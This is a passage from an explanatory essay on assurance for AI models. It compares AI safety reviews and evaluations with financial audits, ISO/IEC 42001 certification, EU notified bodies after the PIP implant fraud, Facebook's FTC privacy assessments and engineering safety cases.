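In a second approach, the auditor develops an independent expectation, using some or all of her own methods, data and assumptions, and compares it with the company's result. For a bank, she might build her own model of loan losses. For a safety review, she would run her own tests on the AI model. If she uses the company's data or methods, she has to test them, or she may reproduce the company's errors.

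The auditor's expectation can be a range, but it must include only reasonable outcomes. Suppose a developer's policy forbids release if a model can complete more than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer measures 12 per cent. If the auditor's tests give a range of 10 to 18 per cent, they support the decision to release. A range of 10 to 35 per cent is also consistent with the developer's measurement, but it does not support release because the model could easily be over the limit.

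The third approach is to look at later events. By the time the bank's auditor finishes her work, some borrowers will have paid and others will have gone bankrupt. These events are relevant to the extent that they reflect conditions at the date of the estimate, and they usually become less informative as time passes and circumstances change.

The same distinction applies to AI models. If users bypass a safeguard a week after launch, and neither the model nor the safeguard has changed, the weakness was there when the reviewer signed. Misuse that depended on a tool the developer added six months later is weaker evidence against the original decision. A first month with no known misuse is not very reassuring, since attackers may not have tried yet or nobody may have noticed them. Waiting for later events is also much less attractive in AI safety than in banking, because the later event may be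 the harm that the review was supposed to prevent.

Even financial auditors often do this work badly. The PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* (2025) lists common failings at firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors never identified the significant assumptions, and others tested them only by asking managers or redoing the arithmetic. The staff also warn that auditors may anchor on the company's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. The document doesn't report how common each failing is, but it shows how easily auditors can end up checking paperwork instead of the judgment behind it. Someone auditing AI safety controls who reads the developer's conclusion before running their own tests would be open to the same anchoring bias.

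### Safety has no ledger

The parallel with estimates fails because the bank's auditor has a ledger that lists the loans and how much each customer owes. She may disagree with the bank about how many borrowers will default, but they can agree on which loans the estimate covers, and the losses can't exceed the amount on loan. An AI developer has no complete list of what its model can do. Its auditor can check the review file against the test logs to see whether someone left out a bad result, but the logs cover only the capabilities that somebody thought to test.

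A dangerous capability that nobody tested for is therefore more like a debt missing from the accounts than a doubtful loan. The PCAOB notes that a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the recorded amount, while an understatement could be larger. Auditors can look for missing debts by examining payments made after the end of the year or writing to suppliers, since a creditor will normally ask for the money. No similar process reveals a hidden capability before a user discovers it.

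Accounts also have a common unit, money, so an auditor can add up errors in sales, stock and loans and compare the total with the amount that would matter to an investor. For AI models, there is no agreed way to add a small increase in hacking ability to a small increase in biological knowledge, or to decide how much of either is material. The three approaches can still help an auditor judge whether a release decision was reasonable on the available evidence, but they are much less help in judging whether that evidence covered everything that mattered.

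### How often do control reports give a warning?

Integrated audits have been compulsory long enough for researchers to check whether investors get warning of trouble from reports on controls. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct published accounts and whose misstatements could be linked to control weaknesses that existed at the time. Only 32.4 per cent had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. The rest had reported that their controls were effective.

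A follow-up by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered a longer period. According to the American Accounting Association, it examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. Some of the 525 may have had no weakness to report, but 314 acknowledged one when they restated. Among the 448 companies that admitted a weakness at some point, 134, or about 30 per cent, had reported it before restating. This is close to the earlier result, though the two samples probably overlap.

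These figures are closer to a measure of sensitivity, the share of bad cases that the reports identified, so they do not mean that two-thirds of clean control reports are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies have a serious weakness, that 16 of those report it, and that the other 950 correctly report effective controls. The 34 companies that fail to report their weakness are 68 per cent of those that have one, but only 3.5 per cent of the 984 that issue clean reports.

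The research design probably makes the integrated audit look worse than it is. The samples include only companies that published accounts later found to be wrong. They leave out companies that corrected a misstatement before publication because the auditor found it in time, which are the cases in which substantive procedures worked best. A weakness is also easier to see after a restatement, which the PCAOB treats as an indicator of one. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose control weaknesses never lead to a restatement.

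Even so, the pattern of non-reporting is worrying. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report their weaknesses, as were larger companies and those that paid their auditors more for non-audit work. Companies were more likely to report when their auditors put in more effort or when they had recently changed auditors or management. These are correlations, but they fit the view that incentives affect what managers and auditors find or disclose. Leading AI developers are large and need a great deal of capital, so there is little reason to expect them to be more forthcoming.

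The penalties for failing to disclose may also be too weak. UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), an account of the follow-up study, describes the disclosure rule as hampered by a lack of enforcement. All of this happened in a system that required auditors to check the accounts as well as the controls.

### Facebook's clean report on controls alone

Facebook's privacy assessments had no equivalent of the second audit. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement with the company over charges that it had deceived users about the privacy of their information. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to certify that the privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information, but nobody had to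 give a separate opinion on whether the information had stayed private.

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to 11 February 2017. It judged them against the privacy programme that Facebook's own management had described, and concluded that they had operated effectively throughout the period.

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Most of these users had never used the app, which collected their data through friends who had.

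The app collected most of the data in 2014, before PwC's two-year period began, which makes it harder to judge the clean report by that number. But Facebook's response did fall within the period. After a newspaper reported in December 2015 that the data had reached Cambridge Analytica, Facebook demanded that the people involved delete it and accepted their written assurances that they had. In 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed.

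An assessor using a substantive procedure might have sampled apps, traced what data each had taken and tried to establish where it went. This would have been difficult because much of the evidence was on outsiders' computers. But if the assessor couldn't confirm that the data was gone, they could at least have reported that. Looking only at controls lets an assessor record that Facebook had a procedure for dealing with rogue developers and that staff followed it.

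Better control testing might have helped too. In its 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook gave developers access to large amounts of user data without screening them first, relying instead on their agreement to its terms. It also alleged that Facebook enforced those terms inconsistently, often based on how much money it made from the developer. If these allegations are true, the controls had serious faults of design and operation that a demanding assessor could have found without tracing any data. The case is therefore evidence against undemanding control tests as well as controls-only engagements.

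The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook imposed a $5 billion penalty and changed the assessor's job. The assessor must now do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on assertions by Facebook's managers. The FTC can approve and remove the assessor, who also reports to a new privacy committee of independent directors. Facebook must conduct and document a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch. This review is very similar to the safety review at the hypothetical AI developer.

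These changes should make a clean assessment harder to get and therefore more informative. But the assessor's conclusion is still about the privacy programme, and the order does not require the additional opinion that a listed company's auditor must give.

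## What does an ISO certificate vouch for?

An ISO certificate is more like Facebook's privacy assessments than an integrated audit with its two opinions. A certifier examines how an organisation manages some part of its work, and nobody gives a separate opinion on the results. Companies buy these certificates for quality management (ISO 9001), information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and AI (ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the standards, some of them with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but does not certify anyone. Independent certifiers do that, and the company that wants the certificate pays them.

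### From the scope statement to recertification

In *management system certification*, a certifier attests that an organisation's policies and processes meet a standard. Certifiers must run their audits according to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Suppose the hypothetical developer wants a certificate for how it manages AI.

Certification starts with a *scope statement*, which lists the activities, sites and services that the certificate will cover. A developer might include its commercial chatbot and leave out the more capable models that only its own researchers use. Someone who sees "ISO certified" on the company's website would have to look up the scope to learn of the omission.

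In the stage 1 audit, the auditors mostly read documents. They check that the developer has the policies the standard requires and has planned internal audits, and they decide whether the developer is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether staff use the management system and whether it works. They interview people, watch them work and inspect records, much as in a test of controls. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that an audit cannot guarantee complete conformity because it relies on samples.

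A *nonconformity* is a failure to meet a requirement. It is minor if the management system can still achieve its intended results and major if that is in doubt. One late signature on a safety review would probably be minor, but a lack of power for reviewers to refuse a release could well be major. The certifier must verify that the developer has corrected any major nonconformity before issuing the certificate. For a minor one, it only has to accept the developer's plan to correct it. A developer can therefore hold a valid certificate with known minor nonconformities still uncorrected, and outsiders don't normally see the audit report that lists them.

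Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Each surveillance audit need not cover the whole system.

A national accreditation body assesses whether a certifier meets ISO/IEC 17021-1, partly by watching its auditors at work. Unaccredited firms can also sell certificates, so accreditation is a good reason to prefer one certificate to another. But the accreditation body checks the certifier and the certifier checks the developer's management system, so only the developer's own staff check the models.

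Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification is supposed to show that the management system meets the standard, that the organisation has implemented it effectively, and that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives. This is close to a combined test of design and operating effectiveness, except that the organisation chooses the objectives.

### Why the mark cannot go on the product

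Product certification has a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065. To certify a toaster, a certifier evaluates the toaster itself against specified requirements, for example by testing whether it can give someone an electric shock. The certifier may also inspect the factory to check that later toasters match the one it tested. If the toaster passes, the manufacturer can put the certifier's mark on it.

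ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to forbid clients with a certified management system from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any other way that people could take to mean the product conforms. A client may state that its management system is certified, provided it names the standard and the certifier and does not imply that the product is certified. Our developer could write "our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" on its website, along with the certifier's name, but could not write "ISO-certified safe model" beside the chat window.

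The rule exists because the confusion is easy to make and companies can profit from it. It is harder to apply to AI models than to physical products because models have no packaging. A logo at the bottom of a page about a new model's safety might comply with the letter of the rule and still mislead most readers.

The models themselves would be hard to certify as products because, as with safety reviews, there is no agreed benchmark to judge them against. The certifier would also have to decide which changes to a model make it a new product.

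### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of an AI developer

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the pattern of other management system standards. The organisation must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, assess the effects of its AI systems on people and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. The organisation sets its own risk criteria, and the standard does not specify a level of hacking ability or biological knowledge at which a developer must hold back a model.

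Certifiers had no AI-specific rules for the first year and a half of ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001. Its subjects include auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, the scope of certification, the wording of certificates and the use of marks. According to BSI's catalogue entry for the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the standard sets specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. The IEC (2025) says the standard is meant to support certifiers' competence, consistency and reliability.

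ISO/IEC 42006 also has a compulsory annex on how long an audit should take. In the final draft, ISO based the calculation partly on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with factors for adjusting the result. More people means more interviews and records, so headcount is a sensible guide to the effort of auditing an organisation. It is much less useful for estimating the effort of finding out what a model can do, since a team of 50 can build a model that takes outside experts months to test.

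### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it was one of the first frontier AI developers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Schellman Compliance, an accredited certifier, issued the certificate. Anthropic hoped it would give "further assurance to our partners and the public" of its commitment to AI safety.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the company's name and the standard, which it describes as setting requirements for an AI management system. By that description, the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not any version of Claude. Its exact limits depend on the scope statement. A reader who wants to rely on the certificate would need to know whether the scope includes research and training or only commercial services, and whether it includes models used internally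 before release.

Within its scope, the certificate is evidence that an outside auditor examined Anthropic's policies, risk assessments, allocation of responsibilities and internal audits, and found them good enough to certify. This is useful, particularly to a business customer who wants to know whether anyone at the supplier is responsible for AI risk. The certificate does not show that the capability limits in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, are set at the right level, or that the company's evaluators found everything a given model can do. The first audit took place before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its AI-specific rules for certifiers, so the final rules could only have applied to later visits.

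### The second check in European product law

For some dangerous products, EU law requires a certifier to look at the product as well as the management system. The certifier is a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU law before they go on sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

The EU AI Act uses this model for a small group of AI systems. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. When assessing the documentation, the body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It gets access to the training and test data where its task requires this, and to the trained model as a last resort. A provider that passes receives a separate certificate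 for the technical documentation.

Few frontier models will go through this procedure. General-purpose models such as Claude come under a different part of the Act, which does not involve notified bodies. Annex VII mainly concerns biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. Providers of most other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring and education, assess themselves. Even a biometrics provider may do so if it fully applies harmonised standards (European standards that the European Commission has accepted as a way to show compliance). Finishing those standards could therefore reduce the number of outside checks.

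The duties for high-risk systems have not started. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the list of high-risk uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not automatically satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard for that purpose, prEN 18286, and opened it to public enquiry in October 2025. Following it will give providers a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to the final version in the EU's Official Journal.

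### Industrial silicone in a certified factory

A second check helps only if the certifier examines the right thing, as the case of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows. PIP sold its implants in many countries and appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body to assess its quality system.

The facts come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP's premises, all announced in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP became insolvent, and a French court convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

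Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in December 2008, had them removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that the certifier's work did not serve to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected improper production.

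The law already required more than an audit of the quality system. An EU directive put breast implants in Class III, the highest risk class, from September 2003, and those already on sale had to be reassessed by March 2004. For Class III devices, the notified body also had to examine a design dossier. But a dossier describes what the manufacturer plans to make. PIP's fraud was to use a different silicone from the approved material, so a certifier could find the dossier satisfactory without detecting the fraud.

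Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the directive had obliged TÜV Rheinland to do. The EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, though it had the power to do so where necessary. But it also ruled that a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

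The Court of Justice of the European Union also disagreed with the German appeal court about the purpose of a notified body's work, which it said was to protect the people who receive the devices. The ruling did not give Schmitt a right to compensation, because it left the conditions for liability to national law. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon had already found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts had until then refused to hold it liable. French higher courts disagreed over the Toulon judgment for years afterwards.

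The duty to act on evidence offers little protection against a competent fraud. A certifier that announces its visits and reads only what the company shows it is unlikely to find evidence that would oblige it to look further. The German appeal court relied on the absence of suspicion, but TÜV Rheinland had done very little that could have raised suspicion.

### What regulators added afterwards

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) asked notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every third year, sending at least two auditors for at least a day. The auditors should check a recently made device, preferably taken from the production line, against its documentation, testing it if necessary. If they need a visa to reach a factory, the manufacturer should give them a signed invitation with the dates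 left blank.

It also recommended checking that a manufacturer's purchases of raw materials match its output. For example, a company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show purchases of only 10 tonnes of approved gel, the other 20 came from somewhere else. EUbusiness explicitly linked this check to PIP. An AI auditor could check computing records in a similar way. If evaluators report 50,000 attempts to break a safeguard, the logs should show enough computer use for that many attempts.

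The recommendation created no new legal obligations, although it told member states to consider a notified body's readiness for unannounced audits when deciding whether to designate it. Binding rules came with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which the EU adopted in April 2017, less than two months after the Schmitt ruling. For a high-risk implant, the changes look like this:

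| Check by the notified body | Old directive, as the EU court read it | 2017 regulation | Would it have exposed the silicone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the quality system | Required periodically | At least every 12 months | Unlikely, if the company can prepare |
| Examination of the design | Required | Required, with adequate physical or laboratory tests | Unlikely, if the tested device contains approved gel |
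| Comparison of materials bought with devices made | Optional without evidence of a problem | Required where appropriate | Probably, if the invoices are genuine |
| Unannounced visit | Optional without evidence of a problem | At least every five years | Probably, if the factory is using the wrong gel that day |
| Test of devices from production or the market | Optional without evidence of a problem | Required as part of unannounced audits | Very probably, if the test can identify the gel |

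If a sampled device differs from its documentation or approved design, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. This requirement is much closer to a substantive procedure than anything in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

The minimum frequency of surprise visits is low. Over ten years, the 2013 recommendation would produce at least three and the 2017 regulation at least two. If each visit had an even chance of exposing a fraud like PIP's, three visits would expose it 87.5 per cent of the time and two visits 75 per cent. Surgeons would continue to implant the devices until the fraud was exposed.

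The surprise visits may soon become rarer. In December 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing the regulation. Routine surveillance audits would fall to one every two years, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *European Commission's proposal to amend the MDR* reports that unannounced audits would take place only "for cause". *Regolamenti dispositivi*, from the Italian trade publication AboutPharma, lists the causes as surveillance or incident data that justify a visit, or a request from an authority. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the changes.

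There is a reasonable case for the proposal, since inspections cost money and most manufacturers are not frauds. AboutPharma notes that the proposal would also add new forms of scrutiny when authorities see grounds for concern. But PIP passed audits for years without giving its certifier reason to investigate further. RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision* reports that a representative of the notified bodies wants to restore some of the surveillance, but with fewer and shorter audits for manufacturers that have repeatedly passed. Notified bodies earn money from audits, so they are not neutral. PIP would also have qualified for fewer and shorter audits, unless its record had included tests of its implants.

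### Certified workplaces have fewer injuries

PIP is one case of deliberate fraud, so it does not show that certified management systems achieve nothing. The best evidence in their favour comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it set requirements for processes, not results.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines whether certification indicates actual safety. According to an earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, the researchers obtained confidential records of who held a certificate from some of the world's largest certification companies and combined them with detailed injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This let them compare certification with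 an outcome that the certifiers had not measured themselves.

The main result was a reduction of about 20 per cent in injuries and illnesses. BSI, which sells certification, publicises the figure in *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?*, but academics did the research.

Companies chose whether to seek the certificate, and those that already cared about safety may have been more likely to do so. Suppose careful workplaces have three injuries a year per 100 workers and careless ones have five. If 90 per cent of certified workplaces are careful, they average 3.2 injuries. If only half of the uncertified ones are careful, they average 4.0. The certified group has 20 per cent fewer injuries, even though in this example the certificate prevented none. Following the same workplaces before and after certification helps to separate this selection effect from the effect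 of the certificate, but not completely, because a new manager might improve safety and apply for the certificate in the same year.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers that obtained the certificate. They used an event study, which compares a firm's performance around an event with the performance expected without it. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved after certification. The gains were larger at firms with more complex operations and with processes so closely linked that a fault in one quickly affects the next. This fits the idea that a management system helps most where people can't keep track of everything informally. But it seems a little doubtful that a safety standard would also raise sales growth, and part of the improvement may have come from better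 management in general. Not every study of OHSAS 18001 has found a benefit.

How much selection matters depends on what the certificate is used for. A customer choosing between two suppliers can use it even if it only identifies companies that were already careful. But a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs certification itself to improve safety, because careless companies would also have to get certified, and the certificate would no longer distinguish them from careful ones.

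Workplace injuries also suit a management system unusually well, because they happen often, someone usually notices them, and the company can change a procedure and see within a year or two whether injuries fall. A developer that uses ISO/IEC 42001 to reduce common faults, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice, gets similar feedback. It gets far less feedback on a rare capability that could cause a disaster the first time someone uses it.

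## How does a safety case use evidence that a procedure was followed?

An ISO certificate shows a customer that an organisation manages its work according to a standard. A *safety case* requires the organisation to go further and argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. New systems in UK sectors such as defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before they can get approval, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) described a marked shift among regulators across Europe, who used to expect companies to comply with prescriptive codes but now expected developers and operators to argue that their systems were acceptably safe.

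A safety case draws a conclusion about an outcome, but much of its evidence can be about process. Safety engineers have long disagreed about how far such evidence can support that conclusion.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the hypothetical developer writes a safety case for its coding model. The top *claim* is that the model is safe enough to release to business customers. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the developer splits it into narrower ones, for example that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack by itself and that it does not leak customers' code. It keeps splitting until a test result or a document can support each claim. Those results and documents are the *evidence*. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, including the reasons for thinking that the narrow claims together establish the broad one.

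Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using a set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. The drawing makes the reasoning easier to follow but doesn't improve it. If the developer forgot that customers' staff might use the model to write malware, the top claim could be false even if every branch of the tree were well supported.

*Product evidence* is about the system itself, such as test results, analysis of its design, and data on how it performs in use. *Process evidence* is about the work people did on the system, such as the reviews they held and the standards they followed. The coding model's score on a set of hacking tasks is product evidence, and the signed safety review is process evidence. One file can contain both. For example, an evaluation report gives the model's score and may also record that a second evaluator checked the transcripts.

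### Does more process make software safer?

Process evidence became important in software because it is so difficult to demonstrate directly that software is safe. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, explain that engineers typically specify the safety of a whole system in numbers, such as failure rates, but that testing and operating experience can provide only limited evidence about software. Standards therefore prescribe how to develop it.

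DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, has five levels. The developer must meet 71 objectives at Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 at Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, ties its levels to failure rates. For a system in continuous use, the top level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, and the bottom level fewer than one per 100,000 hours. No software developer observes a failure rate of one in 100 million hours. Instead, the developer uses the techniques that the standard recommends for the top level, and others infer from this that the software is good enough.

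In *Software Safety*, McDermid asked how much evidence supports this inference, and whether risk varies with the level. The levels in IEC 61508 imply a thousandfold difference between top and bottom. Careful development may well reduce failures, but a list of techniques gives no reason to believe that particular figure. McDermid then discussed the potential advantages of product-based evidence. In a 2007 report edited by Daniel Jackson, Martyn Thomas and Lynette Millett, the US National Academies similarly called on developers to make explicit claims about dependability and back them with evidence, because following a good process was not enough.

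In slides for a talk, the software engineer Parnas (2011) wrote that we can certify that a review process was correct "but not that all errors were found". Another set of slides, *5 Criteria for Credibility*, dismisses process arguments as arguments by "delegation", with minimal credibility, and accepts them from a consumer of a component but not from its producer. This distinction makes some sense, because a company that buys a component may have to trust how the supplier made it, while the supplier can examine the component itself.

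Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, compare software with a baby walker, which someone certifies by performing precisely defined tests and measuring the results. They want software certification to work the same way, though they accept that the tests will have to be specific to the domain and sometimes to the product. This aim is reasonable for an insulin pump but harder to achieve for a general-purpose AI model, which people use for thousands of different tasks.

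The best reply to the critics is that airliners have flown for decades with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors, and accidents in which that software failed to meet its requirements are very rare. The prescribed process seems to have worked in practice. It also includes extensive testing of the actual code, so "process" is a slightly unfair label.

The record is good evidence that civil aviation as a whole produces safe software, but much weaker evidence that the levels themselves work. Aircraft also have backup systems, trained pilots, thorough accident investigations and manufacturers with decades of experience, and a low accident rate doesn't show how much each contributed. The record also doesn't show that Level A software fails less often than Level B software would in the same job. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show that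 a process of this kind can miss dangerous requirements. Flight-control software that largely did what its requirements specified repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor.

For AI developers, even this defence is unavailable. Their reviews have no decades of service behind them, and the product changes every few months.

Practice has moved some way towards the critics' position. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs* discusses off-the-shelf digital devices in nuclear power plants. Assessors often justified such a device by examining how its manufacturer developed it or by citing a certificate, assuming that accepted practice implied adequate safety. Over about 20 years, the trend has been towards explicit claims about the device, supported by arguments and evidence.

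Throwing out the standards would be a mistake. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises people who think compliance is sufficient, since the field has no consensus on the standards. He also criticises people who write safety cases but ignore the experience that the standards contain, and he thinks it is sensible to combine the two approaches. Advocates of safety cases also face a version of McDermid's question. According to Habli and colleagues, they have justified the method by theories of argument and by plausible, common-sense reasoning. Neither shows whether systems with safety cases have fewer accidents.

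### A separate argument for confidence

Even if process evidence cannot show that a system is safe, it can show whether the product evidence is trustworthy. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York worked on combining the two kinds of evidence in the 2000s. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement that splits the safety case into two linked arguments.

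The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must have a direct role in preventing a hazard. A pump's safety argument can include the claim that the pump cannot deliver a double dose, but not the claim that engineers reviewed its software, because that isn't a property of the pump. The *confidence argument* gives a sceptical reader reasons to believe the safety argument, and it contains most of the process evidence.

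The safety argument relies on three kinds of assertion: that the narrow claims are enough to establish the broad one, that background material such as the list of hazards is correct, and that each piece of evidence supports its claim. In the confidence argument, the writers have to give grounds for believing each important assertion, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and explain why those gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an *assurance deficit*.

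Hawkins and colleagues assess each piece of evidence for both trustworthiness and appropriateness. Evidence is *trustworthy* if it is free from flaws. Test results are untrustworthy if the testers departed from the procedure, tested the wrong version or corrupted the data afterwards. Evidence is *appropriate* if it is the right evidence for the claim. Even a flawless test of a pump's battery is not appropriate evidence that the pump delivers the right dose. Hawkins and colleagues say that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue than appropriateness, and they want the safety case to address both so that its writers pay attention to each.

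The paper's worked example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The safety argument covers five hazards, including excess insulin, electric shock and infection, and relies on the pump's design documents. Those documents might be wrong because the word processor corrupted the file or because someone cited an old version. A patient might also have altered the pump, so that it no longer matches its documented design. The paper accepts the risk of a corrupted file because nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor and because tests of the pump itself would reveal a discrepancy. The tests matter more, since they would reveal it even if nobody had noticed the software fault.

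When a gap is too large to tolerate, the developer can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add independent evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument. Only the last might consist of more process evidence, such as another signature.

Hawkins and colleagues also warn that several lines of evidence can share a weakness. Rushby's *Scientific Certification* describes the same problem in engineering. A backup unit is useful if it fails independently of the main one, which is often true when parts wear out. But software is "nothing but design", and even versions designed by separate teams often fail in correlated ways. Likewise, three AI evaluations that use the same prompting method may provide closer to one evaluation's worth of evidence than three.

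### The coding model's hacking score

Suppose the coding model scored 12 per cent on the hacking tasks in the earlier example, where the limit was 20 per cent. An auditor then tests the controls over the evaluation and finds no deviations. She confirms that the evaluators used the version the developer released, ran every task, made the required ten attempts at each, and copied the results correctly from the logs.

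| Claim in the safety case | Where it belongs | Does the clean control test support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack by itself | Safety argument | Only through the claims below |
| The model completed 12% of the tasks | Safety argument | Yes, by showing that the reported score is genuine |
| The evaluators ran the evaluation as specified | Confidence argument, on trustworthiness | Yes, directly |
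| The evaluation would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one | Confidence argument, on appropriateness | No |
| A model that scores below 20% cannot carry out a serious attack | Confidence argument, on the inference | No |

To support the fourth claim, the developer could have outside experts try to get better performance from the model, or run the evaluation on a model that it knows has the ability. To support the fifth, it would need to know how task scores relate to success in realistic attacks. If the auditor stops at the third row and the developer skips to the first in its summary, a reader could easily think she had endorsed the whole case.

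The third row still has some value, depending on how good the evaluation is. Suppose one in five models at this stage has the dangerous ability, models without it always pass, and a botched evaluation never reveals the ability. The table gives the chance that a model has the ability despite passing.

| Share of dangerous models that a properly run evaluation reveals | Reader is 90% sure that evaluators ran it properly | Reader is 99% sure |
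|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

A clean control test that raises the reader's confidence from 90 to 99 per cent reduces the risk by about a tenth with the weaker evaluation and by about two-fifths with the better one. Improving the evaluation reduces the risk more than the test does in either case. The numbers are invented, but as with skipped reviews, checking that staff followed the procedure helps most when the procedure is good.

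### Looking for reasons the claim is false

A *defeater* is a reason why a claim may be false, or why the evidence for it may not support it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their framework for writing safety cases. The writers and reviewers of a case look for doubts, record them, and investigate each one. They then either answer the doubt or change the case. The record stays in the file, so a later reader can see which doubts they considered and how they dealt with them.

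One defeater for the coding model is that attackers will try more than ten times. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of completing a certain attack on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10 per cent in ten attempts, and

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent in 300 attempts.

The evaluators would probably record a failure on a task that a patient attacker would almost certainly complete. The auditor's control test cannot resolve this defeater, because it shows only that the evaluators made the ten attempts the procedure required, not that ten attempts are enough. The developer could resolve it by running far more attempts, or by showing that its monitoring would stop an attacker long before the 300th attempt.

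A failed control test is itself a defeater, but a limited one. If the auditor discovers that the evaluators tested last month's version, the score of 12 per cent no longer supports any claim about the released model. The developer has to run the evaluation again, but the released model may still be harmless. A successful attack by the released model, by contrast, would show that the safety claim was false.

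Defeaters also help to counter bias. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance done after the fact and safety cases treated as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. He thinks better working methods will help more than new notations or tools, and he wants people writing safety cases to look for ways in which the system may not be safe. This is good advice, but it concerns process. A developer could record 50 weak doubts, answer them all and pass a test of the control "staff must record and resolve defeaters". So someone outside the team has to be free to add doubts that the team would prefer not to answer.

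### The Nimrod safety case

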